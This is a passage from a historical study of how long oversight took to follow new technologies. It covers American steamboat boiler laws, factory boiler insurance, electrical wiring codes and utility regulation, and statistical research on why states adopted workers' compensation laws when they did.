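| 1844–47 | 43 | 342 | 9.6 | 74 | 1.0 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 8.2 | 105 | 1.0 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 2.4 | 19 | 0.3 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 346 | 2.2 | 42 | 0.3 |

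Explosions per person-mile had fallen by nearly two-thirds before the 1852 Act. Langlois and colleagues conclude that boilers had been getting steadily safer from the beginning and that the Act sped up this trend. They credit better workmanship and, just before 1852, stronger boiler heads and the "doctor" pump, which kept feeding water while the boat was stopped. Ownership was also passing from large groups of partners to single owners, who had more reason to watch their engineers.

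But most of the earlier fall came around 1838, and improvement was slow from then until 1852. Explosions per ton of boats did not fall at all in those years, and the death rate ended higher than it began. The person-mile figures look better partly because boats were carrying more people. A boat that doubles its passengers halves its explosions per person-mile, even if its boilers are as dangerous as before. The per-ton figures understate the improvement, because boats were also running faster and on more days of the year, so each boiler was doing more work. Progress in the 1840s was probably modest, somewhere between what the two measures show. That is less than the "steadily increasing" safety that Langlois and colleagues describe, and it supports Burke's case more than they allow.

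### What the regression can support

To separate the laws from the trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the 36 years from 1825 to 1860. In simplified form:

log of explosions per person-mile = constant − 0.176 × year + 1.747 × log of fleet age + 4.129 × log of average load − 1.049 × L

Average load is the number of people a boat typically carried. L is 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853, so its coefficient measures any sudden shift when the second Act took effect. A coefficient of −1.049 on a log scale means explosions fell to about 35 percent of the level the rest of the equation predicts. The standard error implies a range of roughly 19 to 66 percent. The estimate for deaths is 17 percent, with a wider range.

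When they added a similar variable for the 1838 Act, it was never statistically significant, so they give that law no credit. This is weaker evidence against the Act than it sounds. Explosions fell from 14 in 1838 to 7 in 1839, and the rate never returned to its old level. The equation already includes a steep downward trend that can account for this drop, and the early part of that trend depends on only two explosions in each of 1829, 1831 and 1832. The highest rate in the series, for 1830, also looks inflated. The traffic table gives the same passenger and crew miles for 1830 as for 1828, although the fleet had grown by more than a quarter, so someone may have copied the wrong line.

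The weakness of inspections under the 1838 Act is a better reason to doubt its effect. Inspectors had no test to apply and depended on owners for their fees, so they are unlikely to have halved the rate of explosions within a year. The standard western engine reached its mature design at about the same time, which may explain more of the drop. The threat of lawsuits could still have frightened some owners at first, before they learned how rarely anyone sued.

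The case for the 1852 Act is much stronger. Explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, although traffic grew. Better pumps and gauges would have spread from boat to boat over several years, so they do not easily explain such a sudden drop. The explosion rate in 1852 was slightly below the average for the previous four years, so Congress was not simply reacting to an unusually bad year after which explosions would have fallen anyway. When Langlois and colleagues moved the break to 1848 or 1850, the effect was no longer significant. With a break in 1854 or 1856, it was significant but smaller.

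They also tested whether the whole equation changed after the Act. Their printed F statistic, 5.31, is wrong because of a sign error. The correct figure is about 3.9, still above the 2.71 needed for significance, but the "after" equation is based on nine years of data.

The equation also implies, implausibly, that a boat carrying ten percent more people had nearly 50 percent more explosions per person-mile. Loads rose fairly steadily over the period, so the equation probably cannot separate their effect from that of the passing years. This weakens the estimate of what would have happened without the Act. Langlois and colleagues project about 131 explosions for 1853 to 1860, against 47 that occurred, which implies that the Act prevented 84. But their projection has the rate falling by about 12 percent a year without any new law, when it had fallen by only about 2 percent a year between 1839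 and 1852. If the rate had instead stayed at its 1848–52 average, there would have been about 170 explosions, and the Act would have prevented 123.

People at the time made larger claims. The supervising inspectors put deaths on the western rivers at 1,571 in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after. The earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors. Switching sources would therefore have made deaths appear to fall by nearly half even if the true number had not changed. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* claimed that no passengers had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the law's first seven months. Its writer had helped get the law passed, but the claim is not absurd, since the data used by Langlois and colleagues include only ten deaths from explosions in all of 1853.

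The best test of the 1852 Act would compare passenger boats with the freight boats and tugs that Congress left under the 1838 law. If explosions declined only on passenger boats, the Act would be the obvious cause. Langlois and colleagues do not separate the two groups, but their data are still good evidence that the Act prevented many explosions. The data do not show exactly how many it prevented or which provision was responsible.

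They suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but their own figures give this little support. The Institute had finished its main report by 1836 but printed only 500 separate copies, and progress was slow in the 1840s. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report that summarized the findings, and there were still 16 explosions in 1850. The large fall came when inspectors began to test boilers.

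Collingridge's dilemma can also explain only part of the delay. Until 1836, legislators could claim that they didn't know enough to regulate. After that they had the findings and a draft bill, but they took another 16 years to pass a law of comparable strength. France had regulated steam boilers since 1823, and Mashaw judges the French rules more technically advanced than the American law of 1852. The Institute had published translations of the French rules in its journal by 1832.

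### Factory boilers: an insurer goes first

Insurers were no quicker than Congress to make steamboats safer. By 1842, according to Mashaw, insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions. After 1852 they were more willing to insure boats that had passed federal inspection, so in this industry insurers relied on the state.

In factories the order was reversed. In 1857, when boilers of all kinds were exploding about once every four days, several young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed a club to discuss science in everyday life. They came to believe that most explosions were preventable and that insurance could fund the necessary inspections. On 30 June 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which by its own account put prevention ahead of insurance. Its policies included inspections, and the company had a direct interest in their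 quality because it would pay for damage from defects its inspectors missed. Fire insurers later took a similar approach to electrical wiring.

According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, the company published design standards for boilers in 1888, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them the next year. State construction rules came later, again after a disaster. In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and another explosion followed in 1906. A five-member Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short set of requirements on pressures, plugs and rivets, which the state legislature endorsed.

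Other states wrote their own rules, and one official recalled a boiler with 22 different stamps of approval. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 to write a single code. Its members included an insurance engineer, boiler makers, a steel producer and two professors. The first edition is dated 1914 but appeared in 1915. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes fierce opposition from some manufacturers, one of whom called the code "propaganda for state control of boiler design". The code was not binding until a state or city adopted it. In 1919 state inspectors formed a National Board to apply it uniformly, and by 1924 the board's stamp was on 20,000 boilers.

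The Hartford company was inspecting factory boilers about 40 years before the Massachusetts rules, and its design standards preceded them by almost 20. It is much harder to tell whether this made the country's boilers safer. ASME counts 159 explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following decade. Winpenny's *Mill Hands and Boilers* cites a figure of 365 for 1897 from the insurer's journal. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year in the 1880s. The number of boilers was also growing, and typical pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. Explosions could therefore have doubled while each boiler became safer, and the totals can't show whether this happened without yearly counts of boilers in use. Comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones would help, but careful owners were probably the first to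 buy insurance.

The insurer could inspect only the boilers of owners who chose to pay, and a struggling business might not. Winpenny describes one such business, the Fulton Cotton Mill in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, which was never far from financial collapse. Its boilermaker had patched one of its two boilers three times in 17 months, and its engineer had warned the girls who worked there what to do if it blew up. That boiler exploded on 13 July 1867, a year after the Hartford company opened, and killed the engineer and five others, including an eleven-year-old boy on his first day of work. A coroner's jury heard two weeks of conflicting testimony and blamed nobody, although a court later held the owners liable.

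That verdict was unusual, because employers could often defeat a negligence claim by arguing that the worker had also been careless. A boiler policy protected the owner against the cost of an explosion. Workers and neighbors gained from the inspection that came with it, but they had no say in whether the owner bought a policy.

### Start and end dates

The table gives the lags for steamboats, in years.

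| Start date | Alabama's law, January 1826 | First federal Act, July 1838 | Second federal Act in force, January 1853 | Act covering all steam vessels, February 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First western service, January 1812 | 14.0 | 26.5 | 41.0 | 59.1 |
| First deadly explosion, June 1816 | 9.6 | 22.1 | 36.6 | 54.7 |

Alabama's law was a first rule, and the 1838 Act was the first federal one. The 1838 Act was not an enforced rule, because its inspections were often a formality and few of its penalties were successfully imposed. The first enforced rule dates from January 1853, 41 years after first commercial use, compared with a lag of 13.5 years for American aviation.

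January 1853 can also serve as the start of a settled regime for passenger boats, since the system of inspections and licenses lasted 18 years without replacement, despite conflict and a major disaster. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury had an automatic warning device installed on hundreds of boats by 1855, and how engineers who distrusted it had forced it out of use by the early 1860s. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people against a legal limit of 376, exploded near Memphis and killed at least 1,500. The 1871 Act extended the rules to nearly all steam vessels and put the nine supervising inspectors under a single head in Washington. Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, treats the lack of a single head as the earlier law's main failing. If the settled regime must also cover freight boats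 and tugs, 1871 is the better starting date.

Factory boilers have no comparably clear start date. Counting from the 1850s, when explosions were already frequent, the lag was roughly 10 years to the first Hartford policies and 50 to the Massachusetts rules. Counting from the middle of the eighteenth century, when Americans began using steam engines, would put the lag to the Massachusetts rules at about 150 years, but there were few engines for most of that time.

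## Case history of electricity: insurers' rules, safety codes and utility commissions

Electric light got written safety rules far sooner after its introduction than the steamboat did. New York's fire insurers adopted a set in October 1881, almost a year before Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in lower Manhattan. But Congress did not restrict the ownership of electric companies until 1935. Because both responses concerned the same technology in the same country, electricity is a useful case for studying why some kinds of oversight arrive much sooner than others.

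### Fire insurers write the first rules

New York's first electric street lights were arc lamps, in which a high-voltage current jumped between two carbon rods and could throw off sparks. A City University of New York history dates the city's first central station to 1880, when the Brush Electric Light Company began lighting Fifth Avenue, 14th Street and 34th Street. Edison was developing a rival system of enclosed bulbs that ran at low voltage. In May 1881 he assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, a textbook that quotes his letter, counts at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of that year. Arc lamps may have started most of them. In January 1882 the Edison Electric Light Co complained in a bulletin that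 arc-light fires had prejudiced insurers and that Edison's system was suffering for it.

*Text of 1881 "Code"* records the five rules that the New York Board of Fire Underwriters adopted on 19 October 1881. Wires needed a double coating and 50 percent more capacity than the lamps required. Wires for arc lamps had to run at least eight inches apart, and each lamp needed a glass globe, closed at the bottom, to catch falling sparks. A building that took current from outside needed a switch at the point of entry.

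The rules required anyone who wanted electric light to apply to the Board with a list of lamps, an electrician's estimate of the current and a three-foot sample of the wire. They had no legal force, but an owner who went ahead without approval risked a higher premium or the loss of the policy. That put pressure on the lighting companies too, since few customers would want an installation that their insurer might reject. In May 1883 Edison asked for a copy of the form the Board used when it approved a company's wiring (*Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to New York Board of Fire Underwriters*), so the Board was evidently checking installations by then.

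In Britain, engineers acted first and on their own initiative, though some later accounts wrongly credit a request from Parliament. The Council of their professional body, the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians, appointed a committee on 11 May 1882, which issued 21 rules on 21 June under the title *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks*. The rules required fuses, and two of them dealt with shocks, including a limit of 60 volts on any alternating current that could reach a person indoors. But the Society could only recommend them. According to the IET's *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations*, British insurers did not recognize the engineers' authority, and by 1899 at least 26 sets of rules were in use. A contractor wiring a house had to satisfy both the supply company and the householder's insurer. It took until 1916 for more than 50 insurers to adopt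 the engineers' version.

Parliament passed an Electric Lighting Act in 1882. *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (Edison, 1889) quoted its sixth section with approval, because it let a government department write binding safety regulations for the companies that the department authorized. The same Act let a town buy out a private company after 21 years. The industry blamed this clause for its slow growth, and Parliament extended the term to 42 years in 1888. If the industry was right, Britain had a short oversight lag, but the Act also delayed the spread of electric lighting.

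### New York's overhead wires

The 1881 rules did little about the danger from overhead wires in the street. A fire insurer paid when a building burned, but not when a wire killed a lineman or a passer-by. Lighting, telephone and telegraph companies had hung their wires from poles all over Manhattan because burying them cost much more.

In 1884 the New York legislature ordered companies in cities of at least 500,000 people to put their wires underground. In 1885 it created a board to enforce the order. The wires needed conduits, but the board did not hire a company to build them until April 1887. A law passed that year gave owners 90 days to move their wires once a conduit was ready, after which the city could take the wires down. Companies also went to court. In April 1889 the federal Circuit Court in New York, in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York*, upheld the laws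 but protected Western Union's wires on an elevated railway until a higher court could rule. By then the city had made Western Union take down its poles in some streets.

On 11 October 1889, a Western Union lineman died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd. Mayor Hugh Grant of New York then ordered the high-voltage arc lights off, and on 14 October more than a thousand went dark (Jonnes 2004, *New York City's First Blackout*). The lighting companies sued in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*, and an injunction temporarily protected their wires. After the court lifted it, city crews cut down miles of wire.

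The law requiring companies to bury their wires was already five years old when the deaths of 1889 made the city enforce it much harder. Even then the fight continued. In January 1891 the New York Tribune's *Against Putting Up Poles Again* reported on a possible injunction against new overhead wires. In May 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *People ex Rel. New York Electric Lines Company v. Squire*, upheld the state's power to approve underground plans and to charge the companies for the board's expenses.

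### Edison's campaign against alternating current

Edison's company sold direct current, which flows one way, at no more than 220 volts. His rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers could raise its voltage so that thin wires could carry power over long distances, then lower it for use indoors.

*Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Post*, written by an electrical engineer, lists recent deaths from street wires. The archive that holds a copy dates it to 1889, but *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) dates it to 5 June 1888, which fits the events that followed. In July 1888, Brown killed a dog with alternating current before an invited audience at Columbia College. He had access to Edison's laboratory for his experiments. In February 1889, an officer of the Edison company asked him to send his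 literature to legislators in Missouri, according to a letter that a newspaper printed that August. Brown also obtained Westinghouse generators for New York's first electric chair and advertised alternating current as the "executioner's current".

Edison's article appeared in November 1889, a few weeks after the lineman's death. He argued that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops. He wanted a limit of 600 or 700 volts on direct current and, ideally, a ban on alternating current. The limit would have cost his company nothing, while most of his rivals' circuits ran at 1,000 volts or more. Anticipating his rivals' objections, Edison wrote that they used high voltage only to save money on copper and land. By his figures, splitting a 2,000-volt circuit of forty arc lamps into four 500-volt circuits would take two and a half times as much copper.

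Forced burial would have let Edison's competitors keep selling high-voltage current with official approval. This may explain why he opposed it, even though his own mains already ran underground and the requirement would have burdened only his competitors. Brown had conceded in his letter that burial "would largely diminish the risk".

Badly insulated high-voltage wires did kill people, as Edison argued, and he was right that the city needed inspectors. He recommended its boiler inspection as a model. But the public got its evidence on the danger from interested parties. By 1890 Brown blamed alternating current for 30 deaths, while Westinghouse's agents, who had the opposite motive, found only one that it might have caused.

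Some officials listened to the campaign against alternating current. The city's chief health inspector recommended a ban on high voltage on 15 October 1889, and the next day the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* reported that the president of the Board of Health also wanted an ordinance to limit the current. In February 1890 the dispute reached Virginia's legislature, where opponents of a bill pointed out that only two of the state's fourteen electrified towns and cities used Edison's system. The campaign did not stop alternating current, whose advantages were obvious once the Niagara Falls generators started up in 1895. The national code of 1897 set separate requirements for indoor circuits above 300 volts and above 3,000 volts. The rival's campaign had influenced the debate for a year or two but had little visible effect on the lasting rules.

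### From an insurer's rule to a national code

Local insurance boards had meanwhile written rules that varied from place to place. In August 1890, representatives of 14 insurance organizations met manufacturers and lighting companies at Cape May, New Jersey, and set up a joint bureau to write national rules. Insurers generally accepted the bureau's rules, but its president never called another meeting, and the electrical companies had no say in later amendments. William Brophy gave this account on the companies' behalf at the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in March 1896, and an insurance man who had been at Cape May confirmed it.

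The 1896 conference brought in architects, fire chiefs and engineers, among them F. B. Crocker, the professor who had collected manufacturers' reports on electric motors. One lighting executive told the delegates that changing rules often forced companies to throw out stock, so the industry wanted a code that was stable as well as safe. The delegates' work led to the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, which they unanimously recommended to nine national associations.

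The code left many decisions to "the Inspection Department having jurisdiction", which varied by place. Morris Mead of Pittsburgh explained that insurers had enough power to enforce rules in some cities, while other cities needed legislation. Pittsburgh gave its inspectors a manual that combined the underwriters' rules with the state acts and local ordinances behind them. Massachusetts already required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. A condition of insurance could therefore become a legal duty with little change in wording.

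Public inspectors also reached people insurers missed. Brophy, who worked in Boston, said established contractors gave him no trouble. The danger came from men who did cheap work and hid it from both the insurers and the city. Factory boiler insurance had a similar gap, since it protected only workers whose employers bought it.

Inspectors and electricians also needed to know which switches, sockets and wires would pass inspection. William Merrill, an electrical inspector for the insurers, began testing them in Chicago in 1894, at the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories. The 1899 edition of the *National Electrical Code* came with a list of approved fittings and advised against using any others. Manufacturers therefore had good reason to seek approval before selling a product, so part of the checking moved from the finished building to the factory.

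### Who controls the power company

Cities had some control over electric companies from the start because the companies needed to use city streets. A city granted a franchise, a contract that let a company run its wires for a fixed period on stated terms. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract*, point out that this arrangement suited early direct-current stations, which could serve only a small area.

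A city that granted a franchise did not always have power over the company's prices. *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* (Troesken, 1994) describes how Chicago ordered its gas companies in 1900 to cut their price from $1.00 to 75 cents per thousand cubic feet. A federal court blocked the order in 1904 because Illinois had never given the city authority over rates. The state granted that authority in 1905, then created a state commission in 1913.

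Alternating current let electric companies expand beyond their cities. By 1917 an efficient power plant could supply about a third of the population of an average state. Massachusetts began regulating electric companies at the state level in 1887. New York followed in 1905 and Wisconsin and Georgia in 1907, and by 1915 a total of 29 states regulated them.

Economists disagree about whether these commissions were a case of oversight catching up. In 1978 Gregg Jarrell found that electricity prices fell more slowly in the states that adopted regulation early, and he concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, who served the companies instead of the public. The rival explanation is that investors needed a more trustworthy regulator because city officials had demanded bribes or threatened to impose ruinous rates. Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, found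 that states with capacity shortages and fewer electrified homes adopted commissions sooner. Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, also found the pattern of adoption more consistent with protecting investment than with creating monopoly profits.

Both explanations can account for higher prices, so Lyon and Wilson looked at investment. A captured regulator would let companies restrict output, which requires fewer generators, while a trustworthy one should encourage them to build more. Using census data for 1902 to 1937, they found substantially less investment after states took over from cities, which favors the capture explanation. The finding also fits poorly with David and Wright's view that escaping city control made regional networks easier to finance. But states did not adopt commissions at random. If they tended to do so during shortages,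 companies might have built heavily for a few years and then slowed down under any regulator. A commission's later effects could also differ from the motives for adopting it, so the studies do not strictly contradict each other. At the least, the date a state adopted a commission is weak evidence of when the public gained protection, since the companies may have wanted it as much as their customers did.

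State commissions had little power over holding companies, which owned controlling shares in local utilities across many states. Suppose a utility has $100 million in assets, three-quarters of it financed by bonds and non-voting shares. The remaining $25 million is in voting shares, and just over half of them, about $12.5 million, controls the utility. If a holding company owns those shares and finances itself the same way, about $1.6 million controls the holding company. With a second holding company on top, about $200,000 controls the whole $100 million. The people at the top could then charge the utility high service fees, which its customers paid. A small fall in the utility's profits could also wipe out the companies above it.

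Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in April 1932, and small investors lost heavily. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in August 1935. It made interstate holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could break up those that did not form a single connected system. The companies fought the Act in the courts until 1946, and it remained in force until Congress repealed it in 2005.

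### Common units and common voltages

Engineers needed shared units before anyone could write a rule in volts. An international congress in Paris agreed on the volt, the ampere and other units in 1881, shortly before the British rules. The International Electrotechnical Commission was founded in 1906 to standardize terms, symbols and the rating of machines. Its first president, Lord Kelvin, had sat on the British wiring committee of 1882 as Sir William Thomson. The commission's standards were voluntary, so they took effect only where governments, manufacturers or buyers adopted them.

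Agreement came much later where people already owned incompatible equipment. Between 1989 and 2008, according to the IET, European countries harmonized their household supply at a nominal 230 volts. Britain had used 240 volts, with a tolerance of 6 percent either way. It changed the nominal figure to 230 and allowed up to 10 percent above it. The change was partly a relabeling, because a supply of 240 volts still complied.

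### Why fire safety came first

The contrast between fires and shocks is the best evidence in this case that concentrated losses speed up oversight. Both dangers were visible, and both came from electric wires in the same city. Insurers, who paid for the fires, had rules within about a year of the first central station. Edison noted that the people killed by shocks were mostly employees of electric and telegraph companies. Neither they nor pedestrians had an organization comparable to the Board of Fire Underwriters, and nine years passed before the city began forcing wires underground on a large scale. The cost of a monopoly was even less concentrated, since it was spread over thousands of monthly bills.

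Visible harm explains the rush to enforce the law in October 1889 and probably the timing of the 1935 Act. It is a weaker explanation for the 1884 law, which New York's highest court later described as a response to the inconvenience and annoyance of wires as well as their danger. No single disaster led 22 states to create commissions between 1911 and 1915.

Technical agreement seems to have mattered less for establishing the first rules than for making rules uniform. American insurers were enforcing rules while experts still disagreed about which type of current was safe. British engineers agreed among themselves in six weeks, but insurers kept using their own rules for decades.

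The power industry's interstate scale helps explain why Congress acted so late, but the usual figure of a half-century lag is misleading because there was no interstate power industry to regulate in 1882. Electric Bond and Share, one of the first large electric holding companies, dates from 1905, so the lag for holding companies was closer to 30 years.

The case of electricity disproves the idea that safety rules always come after mass use. It cannot show how much each explanation contributed, because fires were visible, local and expensive for insurers all at once. It also cannot show how many fires or deaths the rules prevented, which would require yearly counts of accidents and wired buildings, comparable to the steamboat records. Electricity may also be an unusually favorable case, since fire insurance was already a large business when the first electric lamps arrived.

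### Start and end dates

The table gives lags in calendar years. Mass use here means that about half of American homes had electricity, which happened around 1925.

| End date | From Brush's station, 1880 | From Pearl Street, 1882 | From mass use, about 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire and shock safety** | | | |
| Insurers' first rules, 1881 | 1 | −1 | −44 |
| Insurers approving installations, by 1883 | 3 | 1 | −42 |
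| New York burial law, 1884 | 4 | 2 | −41 |
| Large-scale removal of overhead wires, 1889 | 9 | 7 | −36 |
| National Electrical Code, 1897 | 17 | 15 | −28 |
| **Control of companies** | | | |
| First state regulation, 1887 | 7 | 5 | −38 |
| State regulation in 29 states, 1915 | 35 | 33 | −10 |
| Holding Company Act, 1935 | 55 | 53 | 10 |
| **Technical standards** | | | |
| International Electrotechnical Commission, 1906 | 26 | 24 | −19 |
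| European voltage harmonized, 2008 | 128 | 126 | 83 |

The insurers' rules count as a first rule only for people who wanted insurance. For everyone else in New York, the 1884 law on burying wires is a better starting point, though it covered only wires in the street. The 1897 code can mark the start of a settled regime for wiring, because later editions revised it without replacing the system of insurers, testers and local inspectors. The 1935 Act has the longest lag of any American measure in the table, but its lag also shrinks the most when counted from the first notorious harm, Insull's collapse, which came three years and four months before Congress passed the Act.

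## Statistical studies of liability reform: factory accidents and cars

New York's fire insurers wrote wiring rules early because they paid for the fires. But until about 1911, American law left most of the loss from factory accidents with injured workers and their families. Over the next ten years or so, 42 of the 48 states made employers compensate them. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could test which conditions made a state act sooner. Cars don't allow as good a test, but they are a useful contrast because courts changed liability law decades before Congress regulated car design.

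### Negligence and the three defenses

To win damages under the common law of negligence, a worker had to prove that the employer's failure to take due care had caused the injury. The employer could still avoid paying by using any of three defenses. "Assumption of risk" applied if the worker had known the danger when he took the job, the "fellow-servant" rule if a coworker had caused the accident, and "contributory negligence" if the worker's own carelessness had played a part. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) gives the example of a steeplejack who trips and falls. He would probably have received nothing, because falling is an ordinary risk of his trade.

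Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Framing the Issues*, describe Jim Hurd, a coal miner killed by falling slate in Virginia in 1916. The slate fell in an entryway, where the company was responsible for the roof, so its lawyers thought they would probably lose in court. Hurd's brother asked for $8,000, and the company settled for $2,500. If the slate had fallen where Hurd was cutting coal, the company could have blamed him or a coworker for not propping the roof. In cases like that, it paid one or two hundred dollars, or nothing.

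Few families went to court, because a final decision could take four years and the witnesses often worked for the employer. In surveys from the early 1900s, about 44 percent of the families of men killed at work received nothing from the employer. The average payment, including families who received nothing, was a little over half a year's earnings.

Workers' compensation paid according to a schedule, regardless of fault. Under New Jersey's law of 1911, the widow and children of a man killed at work received 45 percent of his wage for up to 300 weeks, with a minimum of $5 and a maximum of $10 a week, plus $100 for the funeral. In return, workers gave up the right to sue for negligence. This was a form of strict liability, with the amounts set by law. Under the law that Virginia introduced in 1919, Hurd's family would have received at most $3,100 over nearly six years, not much more than the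 $2,500 they got, but the payment would not have depended on where the slate fell.

Fishback and Kantor estimate that employers paid victims' families about one and a half to three times as much after the change. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000), another chapter of the same book, gives a range of 1.7 to 4. Part of the spread reflects real differences in how generous states were. Payments by Hurd's employer rose by about 75 percent under Virginia's meager law, while payments in Wisconsin rose from about 25 cents to 82 cents per $100 of wages. The figure of 4 also appears to include savings on lawyers' fees.

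Some workers paid for these benefits through lower wages. In coal mining, hourly pay fell by about 1.7 cents for each extra cent of expected benefits, roughly the employer's cost of insuring that extra cent. Wages in the unionized building trades did not fall. Even workers who took a pay cut may have been better off, because most could not buy enough accident insurance on their own.

It is less clear that workers' compensation prevented accidents. One study found that deaths from machinery fell after states adopted it, but a reanalysis with more control variables found a smaller effect that could have been zero. In coal mining, Fishback found that death rates were 28 percent higher under workers' compensation. Miners were paid by the ton, and he and Kantor argue that they took more chances once an injury no longer meant losing everything. Supervisors could not watch men scattered through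 a mine as they could on a factory floor. In *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, a review of the book, Aldrich (2001) is not convinced. He points out that metal mines must have been just as hard to supervise, yet deaths there declined. He suggests that many small coal mines paid premiums that did not fully depend on their own accident records. If so, the law raised the cost of accidents for the industry without giving each owner much reason to prevent them.

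### Which states adopted first

The United States adopted workers' compensation later than several European countries, which introduced it in the late nineteenth century, as Fishback notes in a survey of the subject. Germany did so in 1884 and Britain in 1897. Most American states followed between 1911 and 1920, bringing the total to 42, and Mississippi was last, in 1948. Some counts give 43 states by 1920 because they include Missouri, where the legislature passed a law in 1919. Voters rejected that law and did not approve one until 1926.

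Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, asked why some states moved sooner. They used event-history analysis, a method that, as McCammon, in *Using Event History Analysis in Historical Research*, explains, suits the question of why an event happens in some places and not in others. Their data cover the 48 states from 1909 to 1930. Each year in which a legislature met without having already adopted a law counts as one observation, which gives 242 in all. The model estimates p, the probability that a state adopts in a given year:

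log of p / (1 − p) = constant + b₁ × (first condition) + b₂ × (second condition) + …

For a state that was average in every respect, p was 4.3 percent. The table gives the main results from *Employers' Liability Laws* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000), the book's statistical appendices. Unless marked otherwise, each figure is the effect of raising a condition by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between observations.

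| Condition | Change in yearly chance of adoption, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unionization of the state's industries | +11.0 |
| Share of the 1912 vote for Theodore Roosevelt, the Progressive candidate | +9.3 |
| Law limiting at least one of the three defenses (present or absent) | +7.9 |
| Share of workers in manufacturing | +7.6 |
| Value added per manufacturing worker | +4.9 |
| Share of manufacturing workers in plants with more than 500 workers | +4.7 |
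| Liability and accident insurance premiums, relative to life insurance | +3.6 |
| Growth in workplace accident cases before the state supreme court | +2.3 |
| Share of nearby states that had already adopted | +1.6 (not significant) |
| Danger of the state's manufacturing industries | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Law that only restated the common law (present or absent) | +0.2 (not significant) |

These effects are large. One standard deviation more unionization raises the yearly chance of adoption from 4.3 to 15.3 percent. The 4.3 percent starting figure is below the raw rate of 18 percent (44 adoptions in 242 observations) because slow states stayed in the data longer. Southern states, most of which adopted late, account for more than half of the observations, so the "average" state in the model resembles a late adopter. The evidence for the three manufacturing conditions is weaker than for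 unions or the Roosevelt vote, and is near the usual threshold for significance.

### Why employers changed their minds

Fishback and Kantor conclude that reform passed quickly because employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain from it. Workers would receive more money with more certainty. Insurers would sell more policies, as long as states did not set up their own insurance funds. Employers' support is harder to explain because the law raised their payments, but changes in the old system had led them to favor reform.

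Between 1900 and 1911, the number of states that limited at least one of the three defenses rose from 7 to 23. Workplace accident cases before state supreme courts rose from 154 to 490 a year. Premiums for employers' liability and personal accident insurance grew about three and a half times, after adjusting for inflation. In the state of Washington, rates for a model new plant with every safety device rose from 45 cents to $1.50 per $100 of payroll. Because of the lawsuits, employers also could not know whether an accident would cost them nothing or thousands of dollars. A fixed compensation schedule ended most of that uncertainty, and employers could recover part of the cost through lower wages.

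Union leaders had meanwhile become dissatisfied with their strategy of attacking employers' legal defenses one by one, because many injured workers still got nothing and lawyers and insurers kept much of the money. The American Federation of Labor endorsed workers' compensation in 1909, and the National Association of Manufacturers followed in 1911.

The danger of the work itself is an exception, because states with more dangerous factories did not adopt sooner, and the states that adopted last had the most dangerous mix of industries. Nationally, manufacturing jobs had shifted toward more dangerous industries, which raised the average risk by about 13 percent between 1899 and 1909. But it was a rise in employers' accident costs that sped up adoption. This fits the history of electrical fires, except that in factories the liability laws first had to move some of the loss from workers to employers.

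The last row of the table suggests that employers' extra exposure to liability mattered, and not just some states' inclination to pass labor laws. A state inclined to pass one labor law might be inclined to pass another, whether or not the first had any effect. But such states should also have passed more laws that only restated the common law, and those laws made no difference.

The union result is less certain than its size suggests. Fishback and Kantor lacked data on union membership by state, so they applied each industry's national unionization rate to the industries in each state. Their index may therefore partly measure which industries a state had. Pavalko (1989), in *State Timing of Policy Adoption*, studied the same laws with a similar method and found that the presence and interests of labor and business groups had no effect on how fast states adopted them, but that states moved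 faster when work-accident litigation and productivity were high. The litigation finding is the safest because the two studies agree on it.

Aldrich also objects that the book sometimes assumes people in 1910 knew the results of modern statistical studies. Employers could not have known how far wages would fall, but they could see their insurance bills, so this objection does not undermine the main explanation.

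Minnesota took about four years to turn an agreement in principle into a workers' compensation law. Kantor and Fishback's *How Minnesota Adopted Workers' Compensation* describes how the heads of the state's employers' association and labor federation jointly asked for a commission in January 1909. They then disagreed about medical costs, whether the law should be compulsory and whether workers should pay part of the premium. Their own members were divided too. The legislature failed to pass a compensation law in 1911 but passed one in 1913.

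Employers and workers also could not easily have made the same bargain privately. Courts generally refused to enforce contracts in which workers gave up the right to sue before an accident. Judges feared that workers would sell the right too cheaply. Twenty-eight states also had laws against such contracts, although many of these laws covered only railroads. As a result, only a legislature could make the exchange.

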